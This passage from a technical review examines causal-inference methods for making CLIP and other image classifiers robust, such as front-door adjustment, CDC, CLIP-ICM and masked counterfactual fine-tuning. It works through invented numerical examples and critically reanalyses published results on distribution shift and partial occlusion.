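Chen and colleagues could reply that it doesn't matter if their method is also an ensemble. A backdoor adjustment is a weighted average by definition, and their causal account gives a reason to combine models with different pre-training data. Using three models produced a larger gain than using five crops, which is consistent with combining models in this way.

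This is a reasonable defence of the method, but not of the claim that C is a confounder. Under ordinary ensembling theory, it also helps to combine models that make different errors. Chen and colleagues discuss two earlier causal methods for unbalanced data. One treats the momentum of the training algorithm as the confounder, and the other treats the choice of domain as the confounder. Better benchmark accuracy can't show which of these variables, if any, is a confounder.

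The causal account does make one more specific prediction, which is that the gain should depend on the models preferring different parts. Testing it would require three ensembles of equal size, with members of similar accuracy:

| Ensemble | What differs between its members |
| --- | --- |
| One CLIP model fine-tuned three times | Random variation in fine-tuning |
| Three separately pre-trained models that all rely mainly on the head | Pre-training, but not the preferred part |
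| Three separately pre-trained models that rely on different parts | Pre-training and the preferred part |

Chen and colleagues report neither of the first two. Researchers would first have to measure each model's preference by hiding parts in many photographs. They would then test the ensembles on other photographs with the head hidden, the body hidden and nothing hidden. If the second ensemble gained as much as the third, even on partly hidden animals, different part preferences would not explain why averaging works. If the third did much better when parts were hidden, the preferences would matter, but this would still not prove that C is a confounder, because Lin and colleagues' explanation also predicts larger gains from models that rely on different cues.

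## What if the confounder cannot be observed?

Backdoor adjustment needs a record of the confounder, and nobody records everything that influences a photograph. Front-door adjustment avoids this requirement by using an intermediate variable S that carries the effect of X on Y. Several research groups have adapted it for image classifiers. One version for CLIP, called CDC, raises accuracy on classes not seen in training by 2.2 points. But CDC leaves out the step of the formula that removes confounding, and averaging four prompts is enough to produce about two fifths of the gain.

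### How the adjustment works

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, introduced the method with the example of smoking (X), tar in the lungs (S) and lung cancer (Y). A hidden gene might both make people crave nicotine and cause cancer. Researchers can still calculate the effect of smoking if S meets three conditions:

1. S lies on every causal path from X to Y, so smoking causes cancer only through tar.
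2. There is no backdoor path between X and S, so the gene affects tar only by making people smoke.
3. X blocks every backdoor path between S and Y, so tar and cancer have no common cause among people who smoke equally.

The effect is then

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_s P(s|x) Σ_x' P(y|x',s) P(x')

The outer sum accounts for the effect of smoking on tar. The inner sum gives the effect of tar on cancer by holding tar fixed and averaging over smokers and non-smokers in their usual proportions. Every combination of x and s must therefore be possible. *An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) lists this requirement alongside the three conditions.

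Suppose half of all people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The invented cancer rates are:

| | Tar | No tar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smokers | 31% | 21% |
| Non-smokers | 19% | 9% |

Overall, 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. The inner sum is 0.5 × 31% + 0.5 × 19% = 25% with tar and 15% without it, so

P(cancer|do(smoke)) = 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 15% = 24%

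P(cancer|do(not smoke)) = 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15% = 16%

Smoking therefore raises the risk by 8 points, although the rates for smokers and non-smokers differ by 20 points. These figures come from a model in which half of people carry the gene, and 80% of carriers smoke compared with 20% of non-carriers. The gene adds 20 points to the risk and tar adds 10. The formula gives the true effect of smoking without any data on the gene.

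### Four prompts in place of tar

In *Rethinking Misalignment in Vision-Language Model Adaptation from a Causal Perspective*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tuned prompts for CLIP on some classes of a texture dataset. Accuracy on the remaining classes first rose and then fell as training went on. They suggest that tuning retains features that help with the training classes but are irrelevant to new ones. In their causal graph, these unobserved features influence both the image and the predicted label. They chose S to be the task-relevant meanings in the image, such as a pet's coat colour, body shape and ear type.

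CDC (Causality-Guided Semantic Decoupling and Classification) represents these meanings with several learned prompts, usually four.

1. During training, each prompt receives images altered in its own way, for example by cropping, shifting or changing the colours.
2. One loss pushes the prompts' text embeddings apart, while another keeps them close to a hand-written description.
3. Each prompt classifies the image separately. CDC turns its cosine similarities into an amount of evidence e_c for each of the C classes. With A = Σ(e_c + 1), the prompt's belief in class c is b_c = e_c/A and its uncertainty is u = C/A.
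4. CDC combines the prompts two at a time. The joint belief in class c is proportional to b_c b'_c + b_c u' + b'_c u, where the dashes mark the second prompt.

A prompt with more evidence has more influence on the answer. Suppose one prompt has 8 units of evidence for "cat" and none for "dog", and another has none for "cat" and 2 for "dog". The first has a belief of 0.8 in "cat" and an uncertainty of 0.2, and the second has a belief of 0.5 in "dog" and an uncertainty of 0.5. The joint beliefs in "cat" and "dog" are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.1, so CDC gives "cat" a probability of 80%.

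The method does not tie any prompt to a specific attribute, such as coat colour or ear type. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such sets of meanings are hard to define without outside knowledge, so they group meanings by the kind of image alteration that leaves them intact.

### What happens to the inner sum

Each value of s in CDC is one class's text embedding under one prompt. For a value that belongs to class c, Zhang and colleagues work out P(y|x',s) in three cases. It is zero if y is a different class from c. It is also zero if the training image x' doesn't belong to class c. If x' does belong to c, they argue that its content already includes s, so x' adds nothing. The inner sum then reduces to P(y|s), which leaves

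Σ_s P(s|x) P(y|s)

The second case discards the combinations that the adjustment depends on. In the smoking example, non-smokers with tar are rare, but the inner sum gives them as much weight as smokers with tar to separate the effect of tar from that of the gene. The equivalent for images would be to combine a dog's features with images of other classes, but CDC assigns those combinations zero probability.

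The same shortcut applied to the smoking data gives P(cancer|tar) = 29.8%, higher than the 25% from the full inner sum, because most people with tar are smokers.

| Calculation | Smoking | Not smoking | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed rates | 30.0% | 10.0% | 20.0 points |
| Shortcut, with P(y given s) | 27.8% | 12.2% | 15.7 points |
| Full front-door formula | 24.0% | 16.0% | 8.0 points |

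The shortcut leaves nearly two thirds of the error uncorrected. If there were no confounding and S carried the whole effect, it would equal the ordinary probability P(y|x), so it never adjusts for confounding. It is a weighted vote over prompts. Y is also the model's own prediction, so a fixed model had no confounding to correct, as with the graph by Chen and colleagues.

### Where CDC's gain comes from

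Zhang and colleagues tested CDC on 11 datasets, training on 16 images for each of the "base" classes and testing on base and new classes. They compared it with MaPLe, a method that tunes a single set of prompts for both of CLIP's encoders. Their ablations, which add one component at a time, give these averages:

| Method | Base classes | New classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaPLe | 82.28% | 75.14% |
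| Four prompts, plain average | 82.96% | 76.06% |
| Four prompts, weighted by uncertainty | 82.65% | 76.78% |
| The same, with separate image alterations | 83.35% | 76.72% |
| The same, with separated text embeddings | 82.93% | 76.83% |
| Full CDC | 83.34% | 77.38% |

Plain averaging accounts for 0.92 of the 2.24 points gained on new classes. The four prompts in the full method each average only 74.7 to 74.9% on their own, slightly less than MaPLe, so the whole gain comes from combining them. Eight prompts weighted by uncertainty reached 77.29% without separating their meanings, so using more prompts works about as well as separation.

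Another reason to doubt the benefit of separation is that Zhang and colleagues tried two sets of image alterations, and their main result for each dataset matches whichever set did better overall. Using the same set for every dataset would give an average of 76.9% or 76.5% on new classes, compared with 76.8% for four weighted prompts without separation. The choice matters most for EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, where CDC gained 9.1 points with one set and 2.6 with the other.

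CDC helped less on images from outside its training dataset. After training on ImageNet, it beat MaPLe by 1.04 points on ImageNet, 0.65 on four shifted versions of it and 0.43 on ten other datasets. A method that removes a confounder should arguably help most under distribution shift. None of these tests varied which parts of an object were visible.

### A bird's feet and body

*Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, 2023) introduces Concept-Tuning, which addresses a failure closer to the one Chen and colleagues describe. For one photograph of a bird, a network trained from scratch identified the species correctly, and its heatmap highlighted the feet. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet highlighted the body and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuned network was wrong and the one trained from scratch was right on 3.08% of the test images in this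 bird dataset.

They also hid parts of images. With only a bird's head and tail visible, all the networks they compared answered correctly. Revealing a bird feeder changed the answers of the two pre-trained networks but not that of the network trained from scratch. This result comes from a single photograph.

Concept-Tuning has two main components. One compares matching patches, such as necks, across images of the same class and of different classes, so that the network learns parts it had neglected. The other is a front-door adjustment, with the pre-training data as the confounder and patch features as S.

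The adjustment should average over other images, but Concept-Tuning computes this average with an attention layer applied to the same image. It also averages the features and makes one prediction from the result, instead of averaging the predictions. Yang, Huang and Wei acknowledge that their approximation leaves the confounder "not fully deconfounded" and add a penalty that limits how much information the classifier receives.

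Across eight datasets, the best earlier method averaged 88.90% accuracy. Learning neglected parts raised this to 89.91%, and adding the front-door component raised it to 89.99%. The front-door component helped more when training data were scarce. It raised accuracy from 58.15% to 60.70% with 15% of the bird images, and only from 84.86% to 85.02% with all of them. Biases from pre-training may well persist more when there is little data to correct them. But limiting the information a classifier receives also reduces overfitting, which is worse with small datasets, so this pattern doesn't confirm the causal account.

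### Recent substitutes for the average

Newer methods also replace the inner sum with an easier computation. *Bridge* (2026), which is designed for images from unseen sources, only needs to estimate the average of S for the given image and an average over images in general. *CausalFSFG* (2025) uses front-door adjustment to distinguish similar classes when only a few examples are available.

In *Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) first group image patches into clusters of similar appearance. They treat a cluster's pattern as causal if one class dominates the cluster, and as confounding if several classes share it. They take S from the image's own patches. The inner sum should cover patches of every kind, but they replace it with an equally weighted list of only the "causal" patterns.

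This rule can fail to remove the cues it targets. If pasture appeared only behind cows in the training data, pasture patches would form a pure cluster and count as causal. On a dataset of 172 kinds of food, the method reached 92.45% accuracy, compared with 88.51% for a standard vision transformer. But the system also includes an object detector and a separate correction for context, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the front-door step alone.

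### Methods that average over other examples

Mao and colleagues do keep the inner sum. Their classifier receives a representation of the whole image and a set of small patches. During training, the patches come from the same image or the same class, so the classifier can learn colour, texture and background cues from them. At test time, it combines the representation with patches from 256 random training images and averages the predictions, so the patches no longer favour any particular class.

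On the worst group in Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 52.0%, while the two-input classifier scored 71.6% in a single pass and 77.9% with averaging. On coloured digits, the corresponding scores were 8.3%, 38.8% and 51.4%, although averaging lowered accuracy on digits with the usual colours from 97.4% to 82.9%. So averaging has its own effect, but the two-input design produces most of the gain.

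Mao and colleagues note that their representation is "not exactly a mediator". In their proof, they assume that every image splits into causal and spurious factors, then use backdoor adjustment over the spurious ones. In practice, their method treats small local details as spurious and overall shape as causal. That could be harmful under partial occlusion. When a hedge hides half of a dog, the dog's visible outline is incomplete, and local details such as an ear or a patch of fur may be the best evidence left.

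*Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2022) approximates the inner sum by redrawing each image in the style of other images. This varies texture and colour but is not designed to change which parts are visible.

The clearest recent test of the averaging step, *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses text. The method compares a sentence's representations in BERT, a language model, before and after fine-tuning, and takes what they share as the stable feature C. A second feature, Φ, summarises the words at the model's input layer. Causal Fine-Tuning combines each sentence's C with the Φ of other sentences in the batch and averages 20 predictions.

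They added meaningless endings to common words in product and restaurant reviews, so that the ending matched the sentiment in 90% of the training examples. In another experiment, the added text named the website the review came from. The table gives F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on test data where the added text matched the sentiment in only 10% of examples.

| Method | Yelp, word endings | Amazon, word endings | Website names |
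| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.2 | 49.3 | 37.8 |
| C only | 57.8 | 53.4 | 42.3 |
| C and Φ, no averaging | 51.1 | 48.0 | 15.1 |
| Causal Fine-Tuning | 58.4 | 56.4 | 49.2 |
| Average of weights during training | 62.9 | 59.8 | 47.4 |

Averaging over other sentences scored 0.7 to 7.0 points higher than dropping Φ, which is good evidence that this step can help. But averaging the weights from several stages of training, which needs no causal graph, did better than Causal Fine-Tuning in two of the three tests. Causal Fine-Tuning did better when the researchers strengthened the false cue, though by at most 1.3 points at the 10% level.

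The model also still relied heavily on the cue. It scored between 90 and 93 when the match stayed at 90%, whereas a model that ignored the added text would have scored about the same in both cases. Yu and colleagues present their causal graph as a guide to designing the method, not a literal description of language, and leave combinations of images and text to future work.

### Can a feature computed from the image serve as S?

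Even outside machine learning, good examples of S are rare. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, knew of no application in economics that explicitly used the method. He also reports the statistician David Freedman's objections that the gene might affect tar directly and that smoking might cause cancer in other ways. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) also describes real applications as limited, but cites recent ones in epidemiology, such as the effect of chronic pain on mortality through opioid prescriptions.

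Breaking one condition can cause a large error. Suppose the chance of having tar starts at 10%, smoking and the gene each add 40 percentage points, and the rest of the earlier example stays the same. Smoking then raises the risk of cancer by 4 points, but the front-door formula gives 12 points. *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022) explains that data on X, S and Y alone cannot show whether the conditions hold.

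For an image classifier, the first condition is that S carries everything in the image that affects the label. An annotator may recognise a dog by its legs when its head is hidden. If the model's S mostly encodes heads, part of the image's effect on the annotator bypasses S, so the condition fails in the case that worries Chen and colleagues.

The second condition seems easier to meet, because a fixed network computes S only from the image. But if each image has exactly one value of S, the inner sum requires the label of one image given another image's features. That combination never occurs in the data, so the data cannot determine its label. A network can still predict a label for such a pair, but whether the prediction is right depends on assumptions like those of Mao and colleagues.

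In Concept-Tuning, the confounder is the pre-training data, which is the same for every image that one model classifies and so can't make images and labels vary together. The data does vary between models with different pre-training, but then it affects the weights that compute S, which violates the second condition. CDC has a similar problem because its confounder consists of features that tuning wrongly retains, and the same tuning on the same classes produces the prompts that define S. Nothing in the method guarantees that S excludes those features.

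Nguyen and colleagues argue that if S picks up spurious features, their method reverts to ordinary training. Yu and colleagues found this when they replaced their two representations with identical ones. The score on the website test fell from 49.2 to 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. A bad choice of S may therefore do little harm, but it leaves the original problem unsolved.

*Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025) applies front-door adjustment to video and names occlusion as an unobserved confounder. It notes that the visual features in its S can be sensitive to occlusion, and adds depth-based features. Depth may help separate a dog from the hedge in front of it. But if the hedge hides the dog's head, averaging over other images can't restore it, and a model that hasn't learned to recognise the dog's body will still have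 little information to identify the dog.

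## Can changing the images themselves teach a model which features matter?

The adjustment formulas reweight existing data. Another approach is to change one factor on purpose, such as the colours of a photograph, and train the model to treat the two versions alike. Researchers call such examples interventional data. Training on them requires no record of a confounder, because whoever makes the change knows what changed.

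CLIP-ICM, the most developed version of this approach for CLIP, raises accuracy on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar sites by about 6 points. But a model can learn from altered examples only about the factors that were altered, and CLIP-ICM doesn't alter which parts of an animal are visible. Two related methods cover patches of the image or swap its background inside CLIP's embedding, but neither teaches a model to recognise a dog from whichever part is visible.

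### Wildlife cameras at an unfamiliar site

Song and colleagues developed CLIP-ICM (Invariant Causal Mechanism of CLIP) in response to their experiments with wildlife cameras, in which linear probes did much worse at unfamiliar sites. The drop was largest at site L46, where a probe trained on the other three sites identified 47.8% of the animals, compared with 78.9% for a probe trained at L46 itself. Fine-tuning the whole image encoder also made CLIP worse at recognising species left out of training.

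Misleading cues explain only part of the 31-point gap at L46. A probe trained on images from the site is fitted to its scenery and can learn how common each species is there, which is useful information that other sites can't provide. So a method trained only on the other sites probably can't reach 78.9%.

### Separating what varies from what stays the same

Song and colleagues assume that two groups of hidden factors, invariant and varying, generate each image. The class influences both groups, but the environment (here, the camera site) influences only the varying factors. In their bird example, wing and beak shape are invariant, while feather colour looks different by day and by night. A classifier that uses only the invariant factors should work equally well at every site.

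Song and colleagues assume that CLIP's embedding is a linear mixture of these factors, ẑ = Az, where z holds the true factors and A is an invertible matrix. Some linear projection of the embedding then recovers the invariant factors alone. They find this projection using pairs of examples that share the invariant factors but differ in the varying ones, because the right projection gives both examples in a pair the same result.

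1. Take photographs from the training sites and alter each one at random, for example by changing its colours, blurring it or rotating it.
2. Have the chat model GPT-4o describe each photograph, then rewrite the description with a different background, texture or lighting. (For large datasets, they did this for a fifth of the images.)
3. Compute CLIP's embeddings of the originals and the altered versions. Call these Z and Z′, with one example per row.
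4. Find the matrix A_inv that minimises ‖Z − Z·A_inv·A_invᵀ‖² + λ‖(Z − Z′)·A_inv‖², where the columns of A_inv are perpendicular and have length one.
5. Project the embeddings of test images and class descriptions with A_inv and compare them as usual, or train a linear probe on the projected images.

The first term in step 4 keeps as much of the original embedding as possible, and the second penalises whatever the alterations changed. The solution has a simple form. Each direction in the embedding gets a score, which is its variation across photographs minus λ times its change under the alterations, and the method keeps the directions with the highest scores. Here is an invented example with λ = 2, in which each direction encodes one feature and the alterations affect only colour:

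| Direction | Variation across photographs | Change under alterations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coat colour | 9 | 5 | −1 |
| Body | 4 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Head | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Legs | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the method keeps two directions, it keeps the body and head and drops colour, even though colour varies a lot. The head scores well because nobody altered it, but its score doesn't indicate whether the head will be visible at test time.

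### Does the theory apply to CLIP?

Song and colleagues argue that P(Y|do(X)) changes between environments and that only P(Y|do(invariant factors)) stays the same, whereas Mao and colleagues proved for their own causal graph that P(Y|do(X)) carries over to new environments. The proof by Song and colleagues requires the probabilities of the varying factors behind a given image to differ between environments. But they also assume that different factors always produce different images, which means that each image determines its factors and those probabilities can't change. To motivate the method, it is enough to make the weaker claim that the link between a varying factor and a class can change, and that a classifier that relies on the link will then make mistakes.

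Partial occlusion breaks the assumption that different factors produce different images. If a hedge hides the heads of two dogs, one with pointed ears and one with floppy ears, a photograph of one may be identical to a photograph of the other. No projection of the embedding can then recover the shape of the ears.

The linear mixture is also a strong assumption. Song and colleagues derive it from the condition that CLIP rates enough pairs of captions just as an ideal model would, and they take CLIP's high accuracy as a sign that it does. Work on feature suppression by Robinson and colleagues suggests otherwise. They proved that an encoder can reach the lowest contrastive loss while ignoring a feature completely, and a projection can't recover a feature the encoder never represented. However, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) conclude from their theory in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM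 from Understanding to Reasoning* that an optimally trained model recovers the causal factors that images and text share, down to the level of words. That result may not extend to parts of objects, because captions such as "our dog at the beach" don't mention heads or bodies.

Song and colleagues also claim that ignoring the varying factors lowers the error rate in the worst environment if the invariant factors share enough information with the full set of factors. This condition doesn't guarantee the result. Suppose that shape alone identifies the species of 80% of animals at every site, while shape and colour together identify 95% at one site and 85% at another. Colour is a varying factor, but ignoring it raises the worst error rate from 15% to 20%. Shape could still meet the condition by carrying plenty of information that distinguishes individual animals of the same species. The proof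 has a gap here because it needs a lower limit on the ordinary classifier's error in a new environment, but the lemma it relies on gives an upper limit.

### How much does the projection help?

A method can work even if its theory has gaps, and CLIP-ICM does improve accuracy on the wildlife photographs:

| Method | L46 | Average of four sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, trained on the other sites | 47.8% | 60.2% |
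| The same, with CLIP-ICM's projection | 57.9% | 66.5% |
| Linear probe, trained at the test site | 78.9% | 83.0% |

The projection closes between a quarter and a third of the gap. On new species, it reached 50.2% accuracy, while fine-tuning lowered accuracy from zero-shot CLIP's 34.5% to 24.6%. Fine-tuning still did better on the species it had trained on, with 63.6% accuracy compared with 56.6% for the projection.

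Gains were similar on iWildCam, a larger wildlife dataset. With a linear probe, the projection raised the F1 score from 41.4 to 46.1 at new locations and from 54.6 to 57.1 at familiar ones. The invariance account predicts a larger gain at new locations, as seen here.

Much of the method's advantage on DomainBed, a standard collection of tests for distribution shift, comes from the wildlife photographs. The other four datasets contain ordinary photographs from different sources or pictures in different styles, such as sketches and clip art. CLIPood, the strongest competitor, fine-tunes the whole image encoder.

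| Method (ViT-B/16) | Wildlife cameras | Average of the other four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 34.2% | 79.3% |
| Zero-shot with CLIP-ICM | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Linear probe | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| CLIPood | 60.4% | 83.2% |
| Linear probe with CLIP-ICM | 66.5% | 83.5% |

These averages correct two apparent errors in the published summary, both for Office-Home, one of the four datasets. The summary lists 71.5% for zero-shot CLIP, but the detailed results give 81.7%, and 71.5% is the score of a different CLIP model. It also lists 87.1% for the linear probe with CLIP-ICM, but the four underlying scores average 84.6%. With these corrections, CLIP-ICM and CLIPood are nearly tied outside the wildlife photographs.

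Song and colleagues tested whether the gains came from invariance or simply from having the altered images as extra training data. Adding the images to an ordinary linear probe's training data raised its average on DomainBed only from 74.4% to 74.9%, while using the same images to estimate the projection raised it to about 79%, so the projection itself clearly matters.

But the projection adds no information, since any linear classifier on the projected embedding is also possible on the full one. It helps by preventing the probe from using some directions, which can reduce overfitting whether or not those directions encode the varying factors. Song and colleagues tried 49 settings with one or two kinds of alteration on one set of photographs, and every setting raised zero-shot accuracy, from 70.1% to between 71.4% and 74.4%. If the gain depended mainly on altering the right factor, it would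 probably differ more between, say, blurring an image and inverting its colours. Setting λ to zero would be a useful control, because it keeps the directions that vary most without using the alterations, but the reported values of λ start at 10.

### Covering patches with pieces of other images

*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) alters images in a way that looks more like occlusion, with the aim of fine-tuning CLIP without teaching it new spurious cues. In the paper's example, every training photograph of a red admiral butterfly shows it on flowers, so the fine-tuned model may learn to recognise the species by the flowers.

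1. Make a heatmap of the regions that the model being fine-tuned uses for the correct label.
2. Cover either the brightest patches (mostly the object) or the others (mostly the context).
3. Fill the gaps with patches from another training image.
4. Train the model to label the original photograph correctly. On the altered one, train it to produce the same embedding as CLIP before fine-tuning.

If x is the original image, y its label and x′ the altered image, the loss is

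classification loss(x, y) + 30 · mean squared difference between f(x′) and f₀(x′)

where f₀ is the original image encoder and f is the one in training. The altered image needs no label. If the butterfly is gone and the flowers remain, the original CLIP should no longer produce an embedding typical of a red admiral, so a model that has started to rely on flowers has to correct itself.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and five shifted test sets. These included sketches, other renditions, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from new viewpoints on new backgrounds.

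| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9% | 44.2% |
| Imitating the original CLIP on unaltered images | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| The same, object covered but not refilled | 77.7% | 51.9% |
| Random patches covered, refilled from one image | 77.6% | 52.7% |
| Object covered, refilled from one image | 77.5% | 53.1% |
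| Context covered, refilled from many images | 78.2% | 51.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gains 12.5 points on familiar images but loses 4.5 on shifted ones. Xiao and colleagues' method avoids that loss, but a smaller trade-off remains. Among the variants that imitate the original CLIP, the one with the highest score on ImageNet has the lowest score on the shifted sets.

Most of the improvement comes from imitating the original CLIP on unaltered images. Their best variant scores 8.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted sets, and this imitation accounts for 7.1 of those points. Covering and refilling random patches adds 1.4 points, and choosing patches on the object adds the last 0.4. The causal analysis guides only that choice of patches and the decision to refill them. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning, reached 52.4% on the shifted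 sets without altered images. With the larger ViT-B/16, the two methods scored 63.3% and 63.0%.

Training on the altered pictures doesn't teach the model to cope with occlusion, even though they look like occluded ones. Suppose the original CLIP recognises dogs only by their heads. When patches cover the head, CLIP's embedding of the image no longer resembles "dog", and the fine-tuned model learns to reproduce that embedding. The method therefore preserves the existing dependence on the head. It does this because it is designed to keep the original model's robustness during fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues say that refilling should distort the object enough that the original model no longer recognises it.

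### Swapping backgrounds inside the embedding

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, estimate whether CLIP would give the same answer if the object were somewhere else. They do this at test time from the image's embedding, without changing the pixels or the model.

A vision transformer's final embedding is approximately a sum of contributions from the image patches. Peng and colleagues compare each contribution with the class descriptions. Patches that match some class well count mostly as object, and the rest mostly as background. Weighted averages then give one embedding for the object and one for the background.

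They use these embeddings in two ways. One is to subtract the background's share of each class's score:

adjusted score = score of the image − λ · score of the background

They call this the total direct effect, because it is meant to remove only what the background contributes on its own. The other method mixes the object's embedding with those of other scenes, subtracts each new scene's own contribution, and averages the scores. The new scenes come from a dataset of places, the backgrounds of other test images, or text descriptions. The final score is a weighted combination of the two methods' results.

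Subtraction helps when the background supports the wrong class, as water does behind a landbird. It can do harm when the background supports the right one. In the earlier invented example, CLIP recognised a polar bear on snow but called it a brown bear on grass:

| Setting | Polar bear, before | Brown bear, before | Polar bear, adjusted | Brown bear, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
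| Grass | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

With λ = 1, the adjusted answer is the same in both settings and wrong in both. Removing the background makes an answer more consistent, but it improves accuracy only if the model can recognise the animal without the background.

Averaging over other scenes only adds a correction to the score of the object's patches, based on how well the chosen scenes match each class. This is because CLIP's score is an inner product, so the average score of many mixed embeddings equals the score of their average. The network never processes a picture of the bird in its new surroundings, so the result can't reflect how the two look together.

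Even so, the gains on Waterbirds are large. "Worst" is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

| Source of the new scenes | ViT-B/16, average | ViT-B/16, worst | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 77.2% | 50.9% | 75.7% | 52.5% |
| Dataset of places | 86.4% | 70.9% | 91.1% | 82.1% |
| Other test images | 85.4% | 82.7% | 90.7% | 85.7% |
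| Text descriptions | 89.5% | 67.1% | 91.9% | 80.8% |

When Peng and colleagues replaced the scenes with random vectors, average accuracy for ViT-B/16 fell to 59.9%, well below that of ordinary CLIP, so the content of the scenes matters. The method needs no training and almost no extra computation.

The size of the gain is less certain. Peng and colleagues used one random seed and reported the best round, which makes results look better than they would on average. The baseline adds even more uncertainty, because Rubinstein and colleagues measured 83.6% on the worst combination for an unmodified CLIP ViT-L/14, 31 points above the baseline in this table. Differences in the class descriptions may explain that gap, in which case they affect accuracy about as much as the whole method does.

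On UrbanCars, which shows cars in matching or mismatched surroundings, the version with text descriptions raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 37.2% to 48.0%. Accuracy on matching images was 89.6%, so most of the dependence on surroundings apparently remained.

### Which changes cover a hidden part?

Each method depends on a choice of what to change and what to keep. CLIP-ICM alters the colour, sharpness and orientation of images, but not their scenery. It also uses GPT-4o to rewrite captions, which changes the scenery but keeps the features that GPT-4o selects as relevant to the class. In one published example, GPT-4o changes a brown background to sky-blue but keeps the statement that the picture focuses on the dog's "head and neck". No pair in the published examples compares a dog's head with its body.

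Song and colleagues define invariant factors as those that stay the same across environments, as distinct from factors that merely survive image alterations. But their method estimates the projection from alterations, so it can identify factors that are stable across sites only if the alterations resemble the differences between sites. Changing colours may imitate differences in lighting fairly well, which could explain the gains on wildlife photographs. The procedure does not imitate occlusion, such as a branch in front of a leopard's head.

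Adding pairs with hidden heads to CLIP-ICM would not solve the problem. If hiding heads changes the head direction by 2.5 in the four-direction example, that direction's score falls from 3 to −2, and the method keeps the leg direction instead. The model would then ignore the head even when it is visible.

Hiding both parts in turn makes this worse. Let h be 1 when the head is visible and b be 1 when the body is, and suppose the embedding encodes only these two facts. A linear feature w₁h + w₂b stays the same when the head disappears only if w₁ is zero, and when the body disappears only if w₂ is zero, so a feature unaffected by either change is zero for every image. The feature a robust model needs is "head or body visible", which equals 1 whether the image shows the head, the body or both, but it isn't a linear function of h and b. A linear projection can find it only if CLIP's embedding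 already has a direction for it.

CLIP-ICM avoids the extreme case because it penalises change without forbidding it and lets the user choose how many directions to keep. Song and colleagues found that accuracy on one group of datasets was highest when they kept about 300 to 350 of the 512 dimensions, and fell when they kept many fewer. Discarding everything that varies would evidently remove useful evidence such as colour, which changes with the light but helps to tell a polar bear from a brown bear.

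Peng and colleagues' method has a related weakness when a model has learned only some of an object's features. If the model links "dog" mainly to the head, the patches showing the body will match the description poorly. The method will then treat those patches largely as background and subtract their contribution, which could make the model depend even more on the head.

Image generators could produce a wider range of changes. In *Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train prompts on counterfactual images from a diffusion model and report particularly strong results on categories not seen in training. In principle, a generator could place a hedge in front of a dog or turn the dog around. But it may also alter details of the dog, and then comparing the original and edited images no longer isolates one factor.

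When part of an object is hidden, the object's label is a more direct training signal than requiring the embedding to stay the same. A dog partly hidden by a hedge is still a dog, so a model can train on the occluded picture with its original label. It can then use the head when the head is visible and learn to rely on the body when it isn't.

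## Do simpler remedies work as well?

Since at least 2017, researchers have trained models on partly covered images with their original labels, without any causal graph. Other simple remedies retrain one layer of the model or adjust the class descriptions at test time. When backgrounds change, some of these remedies help as much as the causal methods do. In a large comparison that tuned all methods equally, plain training also did about as well as methods designed to find invariant features. There is little evidence on how well the simple remedies handle hidden parts, and even less for the causal methods.

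### Covering parts of the training images

In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) left each training image unchanged with a probability of one half. Otherwise, they replaced a random rectangle, covering 2 to 40% of the image, with random pixel values. When the rectangle covers a dog's head, training should again push the model to learn the dog's body.

Random cropping, a routine part of training, also removes parts of objects, but only at the edges of the picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, cropping alone lowered the error rate from 11.3% to 6.3%, while erasing alone lowered it only to 10.1%. Erasing still helped when added to cropping and mirror-flipping, reducing the error rate from 5.2% to 4.3%.

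The benefit was much larger on occluded images. With half of each test image covered, accuracy was 43.6% with erasing and 25.0% without it. But the test used the same kind of randomly coloured rectangle as the training, so the result may not carry over to branches or snow. Training on specks could also reduce accuracy on clear images. When Zhong and colleagues scattered a similar amount of noise over single pixels, the error rate on these images rose from 5.2% to 6.5%. Van Woerden and colleagues recommend imitating the obstructions expected in use, such as rain streaks or a sliding block.

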